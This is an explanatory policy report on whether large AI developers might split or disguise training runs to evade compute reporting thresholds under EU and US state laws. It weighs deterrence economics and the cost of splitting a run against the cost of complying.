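# Would large AI firms evade compute reporting? Incentives, deterrents and corporate precedents

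## What compute reporting rules require and what it means to split a training run

Compute reporting rules legally require an AI developer to notify a regulator, keep documents or publish information once the computation used to develop one of its models, or the capacity of one of its data centres, passes a set threshold. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written such thresholds into law, and a US presidential order set them earlier. A company could try to avoid these duties by keeping the measured amount down or making it look smaller than it is. For example, it could split a large training run among several sites, accounts, cloud providers, subsidiaries or time periods so that no single piece looks large.

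Whether a large developer would split a training run to avoid reporting is disputed. None is publicly known to have done it, so the evidence is indirect and comes from developers' incentives, what outsiders can observe, and how firms have behaved in comparable situations.

Lawmakers chose computation because they cannot directly measure the danger of an unfinished model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, lists three advantages: developers can estimate the amount before training, others can verify it afterwards, and only expensive models reach the threshold, which leaves out small companies and universities. The article recommends using a threshold only as a filter for further scrutiny, since computation tracks risk imperfectly and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given level of ability.

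### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer spends about six operations on each parameter: roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Hence the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

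training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation gives 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 8% fewer tokens (13.8 trillion), the same model would come to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

The guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, and a utilisation of 50%. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 25 days to train the 120-billion-parameter model. Neither formula takes the chips' location into account.

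What belongs in the total is less settled. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The EU count is wider. The European Commission expects providers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities:

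- pre-training and later fine-tuning;
- the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including samples that the developer throws away;
- the training of any earlier models whose weights (the trained parameter values) go into the new one.

Providers may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. They may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, which leaves some room for honest disagreement near the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

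### Who must tell whom, and when

Some rules require a developer to report its compute figure, so evading them means withholding the report or filing a false number. Other rules use the figure only to decide which developers have other duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Because the developer calculates the figure privately under these rules, it can avoid the duties by acting as though the total were below the threshold.

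The first American compute reporting rule was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which introduced what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the order's two triggers for reports to the federal government. The model threshold was 10^26 FLOP of compute used to train a single model. The cluster threshold covered a group of connected chips in a single data centre, with networking of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular filings, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. Neither the order nor the proposal imposes any duty today.

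The EU AI Act is now the main law under which a regulator receives a model's training compute figure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, gives the threshold as cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the high-impact condition or the provider learns that it will.

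Under that second alternative, the guidelines expect developers to estimate total compute before pre-training starts, since they allocate chips long before a run, and to notify then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider with a lower estimate should keep tracking the compute it actually uses throughout the model's life. In the notification, providers report the amount in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how they arrived at it. The duty applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its offices.

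A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model, and it can use other criteria to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to an account on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. The account mentions no dispute over training compute. The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory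 threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The American state laws are mainly of the second kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full statute, which covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million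 in the previous calendar year. A firm could not escape that tier by moving a project into a small subsidiary, because the parent's revenue counts too.

Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from their internal use of frontier models.

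Training compute is not on these lists, and no provision requires a developer to tell the state that a model has passed 10^26 operations. The legislature showed some concern about this by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to revise the definitions. One factor the department must weigh is whether outsiders can verify that a model falls within them.

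New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's bill text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York.

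The newer laws in New York and Illinois require a large developer to identify itself, which California's does not. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a disclosure statement that such a developer files with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for privately or closely held companies, ownership. These don't include a FLOP figure, but a company that files effectively admits that it has or plans a model above 10^26 FLOP. Illinois also requires a statement, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. It is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, which Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes.

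| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
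| Disclosure statement (large developers) | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | On file by 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly; summary and redacted report to both recipients and the public |
| Sources | AGORA; DLA Piper | New York State Senate; Cybersecurity Law Report | Carahsoft; Greenberg Traurig; Skadden |

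All three states shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

### Why the type of threshold matters

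Splitting a run means dividing one training job across sites, accounts, providers, legal entities or periods. Using more sites does not avoid a threshold that applies to a model's total compute. If four sites share a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP equally, each performs 5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold, but the model's total is still 2 × 10^26. Splitting the run over time also gains little. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of pre-training onwards as work on the same model, and the California and New York texts count compute from later modifications along with the original run.

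A cluster threshold instead applies to each group of chips separately. The old federal threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s in one data centre, using the Commission's figure for that chip. An owner with three centres of 40,000 H100s each would have exceeded that capacity in total but had nothing to report under the cluster rule. Working together at half their peak speed, the three centres could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days.

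Executive Order 14110 had a weakness of this kind. Harned observes that section 4.2(c)(iii), on models that could aid malicious cyber activity, applied the 10^26 figure only to training in a single data centre above the cluster line, so a developer could have avoided that provision by training across several. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, kept the same capacity and networking figures but dropped the single-data-centre condition.

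The EU, California and New York all set their thresholds per model, and Illinois closely follows the two states, so splitting a training run does not currently change a developer's duties. Splitting could help the developer only by hiding the total from others. Hiding a duty that applies is unlawful evasion, unlike lawful avoidance, in which a firm arranges its work so that the rule never applies. The developer of the 2 × 10^26 model would need to conceal at least half of its training to appear exempt in the American states, and at least 95% to appear below the EU's threshold.

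### Three forms of compute structuring

Compute structuring is splitting or altering computing work to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where "structuring" means breaking a large transaction into smaller ones to stay below the amount that a bank must report. Seferis and Fist (2026) distinguish three forms of compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

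In the sequential form, a developer splits the training run into consecutive stages. Each stage starts from the previous stage's partly trained weights and can run under a different account or at a different provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economical method because it changes the logistics but hardly affects the training.

In the parallel form, several accounts or providers each train a copy of the model at the same time on their own share of the data, and the copies periodically exchange updates. In ordinary training these exchanges require very fast links, so the method depends on low-communication training, in which the groups of chips exchange updates rarely. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite cut communication about 500-fold, but they used models of at most a billion parameters and four servers of eight chips each. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025),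 in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that start-ups had since trained models of about 10 billion parameters, a twelfth of the size of the example model above, on chips on different continents. Those models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though their makers mainly wanted to prove that the method worked.

In the disguised form, which Seferis and Fist call masking, a developer makes training look like other work to outside observers. It might add fake internet traffic so that training resembles a model answering users' questions, or imitate the memory and network patterns of a weather simulation.

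All three forms assume an observer who sees individual jobs rather than the total, and Seferis and Fist have cloud providers in that role. Their proposal relies on providers to verify customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They say this arrangement is only partly in place. The laws described above put the duty to report on the developer, who knows the total compute however the work is split.

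Large developers also split runs for ordinary reasons, mainly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can deliver that much power to one site, so developers combine several. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither company has disclosed how far apart the data centres were. Kryś and colleagues expect the practice to grow but are unsure how likely anyone is to use the same techniques to avoid oversight.

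A split run is therefore not suspicious in itself. A developer that splits a run because it is short of electricity would look much the same to an outsider as one evading a rule, since both send model updates between distant buildings. They differ in why they split the run and in whether they add up the compute from all its parts when comparing their total with the threshold.

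## Three views on whether a large developer would evade

Researchers and policy writers disagree about whether a large developer would split a training run to escape reporting. Some think it could happen if the rules became burdensome enough. Others think the few companies able to train models above the reporting threshold are too conspicuous to get away with it. A third group considers evasion almost irrelevant, because developers can lawfully stay below the threshold, press governments to change it, or wait for better training methods to make it obsolete.

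### The deterrence condition

A model from economics helps to locate the disagreement. The economist Gary Becker published it in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) and meant it to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as theft and violence. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, meaning its value to them averaged over the possible outcomes, exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in another way. Offenders need not have unusual motives on this account. They face different benefits and costs from other people. The formula is:

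expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, including any non-monetary satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U is the offender's utility from a given sum. The offender is left with Y − f with probability p, and otherwise keeps all of Y. If the offender is indifferent to risk, utility is proportional to money and the formula reduces to Y − p × f.

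The deterrence condition applies the same reasoning to compute reporting. Let G be what a developer expects to gain by evading a rule instead of taking its best lawful option. Let p be the chance that someone detects the evasion, and L everything the developer would then lose, including fines, customers and any part of the gain it had to give up. The prospect of discovery deters evasion when

G < p × L

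A one-in-ten chance of discovery is therefore enough only if the loss is more than ten times the gain.

This simple version leaves out attitudes to risk. Doubling p while halving f keeps p × f the same, but a larger, less likely penalty deters people who dislike risk more than a smaller, likelier one does, and the reverse is true for people who enjoy risk. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, including burglary and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the punishment. Those estimates describe individual criminals and may be a poor guide to how a company's board would act.

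Becker adds a third variable to p and f, covering a person's lawful income and willingness to break the law. Offences fall if lawful work pays better or people become more law-abiding.

### Evasion once the rules bind

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, describes how a well-funded developer might evade compute reporting. In this scenario, the developer faces both a model threshold and a cluster threshold. It trains on many clusters that are each too small to report, and unlawfully leaves the model unreported.

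Rahman simulates such runs on groups of chips, each group no more powerful than 16 H100s, connected at ordinary home broadband speeds. He finds the runs could exceed the European and American model thresholds. The method costs more than training in one place, and he calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" for now. But he thinks developers "may be willing to pay the price" if regulation becomes a bottleneck.

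Rahman also argues that a developer currently gains nothing from a training run longer than about four and a half months, because a competitor could start later with better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget and still finish first. The limit in years is one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of those three inputs. He estimates that an international agreement strict enough to slow all three would raise the limit to about two years. An evader could then train slowly on poorly connected chips without falling behind, although a longer operation gives investigators more time to find it.

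The simulation goes well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. According to Rahman, the largest published run using this family of low-communication methods took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold. He considers the finding that such methods can cross the thresholds robust, but is much less sure of the precise figures above 10^26 FLOP.

### The fear that rivals will cheat

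Competition could make evasion attractive even to a developer that would prefer to comply. Suppose a rule would delay two rivals equally. If only one obeys, it falls behind and may lose customers to the other. A developer that expects its rival to cheat therefore has a higher G, because evading would let it avoid those losses, even though the rule and the penalty haven't changed.

Writers on international agreements make this argument about states. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, argues that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires verification on all sides. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that verification reduces a state's expected gain from breaking an agreement by making a large lead harder to build. For companies too, early detection would lower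 G as well as raise p.

There is some experimental evidence that people in a race respond to their rivals in this way. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the payoffs for each round:

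| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe development earns a company 1.4 more per round than safe development, whatever its opponent does. The company that makes the most progress also wins a prize of 100, but each company risks losing everything it has earned. Participants' choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

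The game concerns safety, not reporting, and it has no regulator. It supports the claim that a rival's conduct matters, but it cannot show how much a rival would gain by not filing a report. That gain is small if the report is short and delays nobody.

Developers may also want enforcement because they fear that others will cheat. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two developers that invest in the same technology and share the profits. Some combinations of choices would leave both better off, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Regulation can solve the problem by binding both, and each would even pay something for it. This works only if neither can evade the rule unnoticed, because otherwise each would again be relying on the other's promise.

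### Too few and too visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, think people overstate the threat from training across many sites. According to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, only around a dozen companies own data centres that can supply the compute for a frontier model, even if the training is spread across several locations. Building many small sites instead of one large one would still cost millions or billions of dollars, so the list of companies to watch would remain short.

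A government could follow those companies' chip purchases wherever they installed the chips. A government programme for sharing cloud providers' records, like the one Seferis and Fist propose, could expose a customer who split a training run among several providers. Building sites in secret would also be difficult, because they would still be large and laying fibre-optic cables between them would require major works. According to the article, future models are likely to need about ten times as much training compute, which would make it even harder to obtain the hardware unnoticed.

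Seferis and Fist reach a similar conclusion about rented chips, calling detection of compute structuring "probably both feasible and practical". They expect fewer than ten cloud providers to be able to host frontier training. They also point out that a developer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it, because training still needs the same computation.

They would count monitoring as a success if it stretched an evader's secret training run to three years or more, by which time the rest of the field would have advanced. They do not claim that it would make secret training impossible. The three-year standard depends on continued progress. Under the agreement that Rahman considers, progress would slow down, so a long delay would leave an evader less far behind.

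The Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same case more bluntly. It calls the secret training of a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely" because the company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government, with a good chance that the truth would eventually come out.

The Transformer article with Heim and Pilz and the paper by Seferis and Fist both identify technical changes that could weaken their conclusions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, requires chips to exchange data less often than initial training does, so developers could spread it more widely. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, told Transformer that this kind of training was not yet well understood. Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if developers could train parts of a frontier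 model separately with almost no data passing between them.

### Thresholds that fail without evasion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, wrote *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in Hyperdimensional after the SB 1047 veto in 2024. He says that in current market conditions he does not "worry terribly" about leading developers hiding their training runs, though he is less sure about other actors. His main objection to a fixed threshold is that it stops working even if everyone obeys it.

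As computing becomes cheaper, more companies cross the threshold, and governments must raise it to spare start-ups. Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, so the higher threshold excludes models as capable as those the old one covered. Ball gives the example of GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters and says was matched on key benchmarks within eighteen months of its release by models with 8 billion. Reasoning models create another gap because they improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, after training is over. Ball thought OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models of this type, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047.

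*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the point about cheaper computing. Its median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Regulators could struggle to check so many, even if every developer reported honestly.

Hooker (2024) makes a broader criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having about 4.5% as many parameters. She also says no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number.

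Hooker expects developers to exploit the measure if they can. She says that vague rules on what counts as training compute leave loopholes, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled some of what counts. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would also make it harder to aim just below the threshold, because developers could not be sure in advance where it would fall.

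Hooker headed Cohere For AI, part of the AI developer Cohere, when she wrote the essay. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*, which is based on the essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer counting. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but that doesn't make the technical objections wrong.

Other critics want to repair thresholds. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine lawful ways to produce a more capable model with less counted compute, such as building on an existing model, and recommend counting more of that work. They cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's objection that a threshold encourages developers to stay below it without necessarily making their models safer. They also note that the Commission can amend the EU threshold, which gives developers a reason to lobby.

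Defenders reply that a threshold is only meant as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as one tool among many, to be used with tests of what models can do. The second Transformer article adds that testing every model instead would burden small companies most. A filter can be useful even if it misses some models, but it still depends on developers reporting the others. Heim and Koessler list enforcement among the questions that need more research.

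### Where the views part

The writers disagree about the gain from evasion in large part because they have different rules in mind. Rahman's strictest scenario follows a proposed international agreement that would ban initial training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Obeying such a ban would mean giving up the model, so evading it could be worth as much as the model. Under a reporting rule, a compliant developer keeps the model and only has to pay for compliance and perhaps give up some secrecy. No EU or state law now in force caps training compute, so G is probably far smaller today than in Rahman's scenario.

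Ball also expects strict rules to push much of AI development into hiding, a result he compares to the war on drugs. He concludes that governments should abandon the idea that they can control AI development, whereas Rahman concludes that they should monitor it more closely.

Lawful alternatives reduce G, because a developer gains less by lying if it can get a similar model without breaking the rules. One alternative is to wait. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and less than 4 × 10^24 in three. A developer content to follow the leaders could therefore wait three years and build the model below the EU threshold, but a leading developer cannot stay ahead by waiting.

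Rahman's view of detection is closer to Heim and Pilz's than their conclusions suggest. He thinks investigators could easily spot purchases of this size by private companies in market economies, and he recommends tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers. Heim and Pilz mostly describe what governments could do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU and US rules relied on companies' own compute figures, without an independent technical check. Cloud providers' records do not cover chips that a developer owns.

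Even a complete list of a company's chips would not show how much compute went into each model, since the same chips are also used to run experiments and serve users. A regulator could know that a company was able to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without knowing whether it had done so. The argument that large developers are visible therefore applies more to their hardware than to whether they comply with reporting rules.

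The claim that a company would not dare to lie depends on L, the loss it would suffer if caught. Spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training can deter evasion if discovery could stop the company from selling the model or drive away customers. The spending is not a deterrent in itself, because an honest developer would spend the money too. If discovery brought only a small fine, the size of the investment would give the company little reason to report.

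Finally, companies may not weigh evasion in this way. Becker says his approach does not require perfect knowledge or rapid calculation, so a developer could follow it with only a rough idea of p. Becker's third variable also allows for managers who might obey a rule because they feel bound by the law, even when evasion would benefit the company. A harder problem is that the condition treats a company as a single decision-maker. An executive could benefit from an early release and leave before the company faced any penalty, so evasion could be rational for that person even if it was a mistake for the firm.

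## Whether splitting a run costs more than complying

Published estimates of the cost of complying with compute reporting rules range from tens of thousands of dollars a year to about $1.5 million per model. Splitting a $500 million training run could add between almost nothing and $1 billion to its cost, depending on how the developer does it. Most kinds of splitting cost far more than complying, so a developer that chose them would need another motive, such as getting a model to market sooner.

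### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed figures. The AI policy non-profit estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which it considered the most demanding version then under negotiation. It counted only the work that the draft would add to what developers already did. It assumed that a team of five would spend three months testing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The estimate also covers technical documentation, a quality management system (written procedures for checking the company's own work), and outside evaluators, who are assumed to fail the model once and then retest it.

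| Cost per model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1.41 million |
| Share of total investment | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The percentages are low partly because "total investment" includes buying the chips, which a developer can reuse. For a 10^26 FLOP model, that investment is almost €2 billion. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for training at that scale, and compliance would cost roughly 1.5% of that. The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules, so it had some reason to prefer low figures, but it also assumed San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones and so raise its cost estimates.

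The EU later adopted different rules and a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show compliance. The Code asks for two main documents, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*: a framework for managing risk and a report on the model. There seems to be no published staffing estimate for the final version. The Code says only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expected big companies to manage the rules for the largest models without much trouble, with one exception.

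*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, which would be $85 million for a $500 million training run. But the same paper cites a maximum of about €400,000 for some types of system, which would be 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system and less than 0.1% of the cost of the training run. A percentage estimated for ordinary business software is therefore a poor guide to compliance costs for the largest models.

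Estimates also differ in whether they count work that companies already do. In 2021 Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included a quality management system in his estimate of the AI Act's costs. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), European Commission staff called this misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. The Future Society's estimate included about €330,000 for a quality management system.

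The US Commerce Department estimated that reporting under its 2024 proposal to implement Executive Order 14110 would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). Each company would have emailed a quarterly notification and had 30 days to answer the department's questions on matters such as the security of training and the results of safety tests. The estimate covered the reporting, which is much less work than the testing.

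In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, divides the total of 5,000 hours among 15 companies. Each would spend 333 hours, or about $34,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers used in a Californian assessment. With only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours. Industry groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. One executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, but her own business helps shops accept cryptocurrency and has probably not trained a model of this size.

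No official estimate of developers' costs accompanied the state laws discussed here. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that complying with New York's bill would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the same wage, the first year would cost $108,000 to $283,000. These estimates are weak evidence because Rinehart opposed the bill and obtained the hours by asking language models to read it. The models read a version that required outside audits, and New York has since moved its law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

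California's legislative analyses of SB 53 estimate costs only for the state. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff and $2 million a year. In the later floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's supporters called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Chamber of Progress, a trade association, replied that the bill demanded an impractical amount of planning for unlikely kinds of misuse. Neither side gave a figure for the burden on companies.

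### What splitting costs

Splitting adds the least overhead when the stages run one after another, because the main extra task is moving the partly trained model to the next site. If the saved state takes 16 bytes per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model comes to about 1.9 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer that in under three minutes. Engineers must also set up and test the software at each new site, but the total overhead could be well below 1%.

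Training at several sites at once is harder. Within a data centre, chips exchange updates several times a second, and they do no useful work while waiting for them. Over long distances, Transformer explains, data in a fibre-optic cable moves at only two-thirds of the speed of light, and large updates also have to wait for space on the cable.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the waiting because the sites average their changes only once every H training steps. A larger H means less traffic, but the copies drift further apart and some of their learning cancels out when the sites combine them. Rahman estimates the share of computation that remains useful after this loss as

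useful share = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

He takes the coefficient α from published research on how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. This coefficient is about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters and falls as models get larger. With 50 steps between exchanges, the useful share is about 91%. The developer would then need 1 ÷ 0.91 times as much computation for the same result, an overhead of around 9%.

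Averaging copies of a model that have learned from different data causes a separate loss, the largest in most of Rahman's simulated runs. This loss also shrinks as models grow, but it increases with the number of copies. A run split across three large sites should therefore lose much less than one split across thousands of small ones.

Experiments suggest that chips need not lose much time to waiting. In Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2026 version that Rahman describes, reduces idle time by letting each site continue on its own and combining the results once enough sites have sent theirs. A breakdown at one site does not stop the others, and the sites can use different types of chip, including older ones. The copies of the model still drift apart between exchanges.

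At the high end, Rahman estimates that training across many small sites on ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training in one place, but he cautions that he extrapolated from experiments on much smaller models.

Better connections reduce the loss of efficiency but cost money. Transformer quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. That is more than 20 times the cost of a $500 million run, although the cables will serve many runs and other traffic. Kryś and colleagues suggest that large companies could also use "dark fibre", unused cable already laid across the United States.

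Staff are a smaller expense, but they can cost more than complying. The Future Society used a salary of €424,906 for a safety researcher, the highest it found at the AI developer Anthropic. Ten engineers on that salary would cost €4.2 million a year, three times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of compliance for a 10^26 FLOP model. A developer might need fewer engineers, or might already employ them.

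Transformer says the efficiency that companies lose by splitting a run is hard to quantify, but that their continued pursuit of giant data centres suggests the loss is substantial. This evidence is indirect, because single sites have other attractions, such as easier maintenance. Companies accept the loss when they cannot get enough power in one place. Rahman cites an Epoch AI study that found developers could feasibly use 4,800 kilometres of fibre to connect 23 large data centres, which would draw 10 gigawatts in total.

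A developer that trains across several sites because no single site has enough power has already paid most of these costs. If it then evaded a reporting rule, its only added expense would be concealment, such as using separate accounts and keeping false records.

### A $500 million training run

Suppose a run would cost $500 million in a single data centre. As illustrative figures, an overhead of 5% might represent splitting the run across a few large sites with fast connections, and 30% a less efficient arrangement. An overhead of 200% corresponds to Rahman's threefold cost.

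The Future Society's total for a 10^26 FLOP model is about $1.5 million at the exchange rate of the time. The table uses this figure as the annual compliance cost, assuming the developer releases one such model a year. That total leaves out some current duties, including Illinois's yearly audits, so the table also uses $10 million, several times higher than any of the frontier-model estimates above.

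| Overhead from splitting | Extra cost | Compared with $1.5 million a year | Compared with $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | 17 times | 2.5 times |
| 30% | $150 million | 100 times | 15 times |
| 200% | $1 billion | 670 times | 100 times |

Splitting costs more than complying in every row. It would cost less only if its overhead were below 0.3%, or below 2% using the higher compliance figure. A run split into consecutive stages could fall below either threshold, as could a run the developer had already split to get enough power. In those cases, cost alone would not stop a developer from splitting to avoid paperwork.

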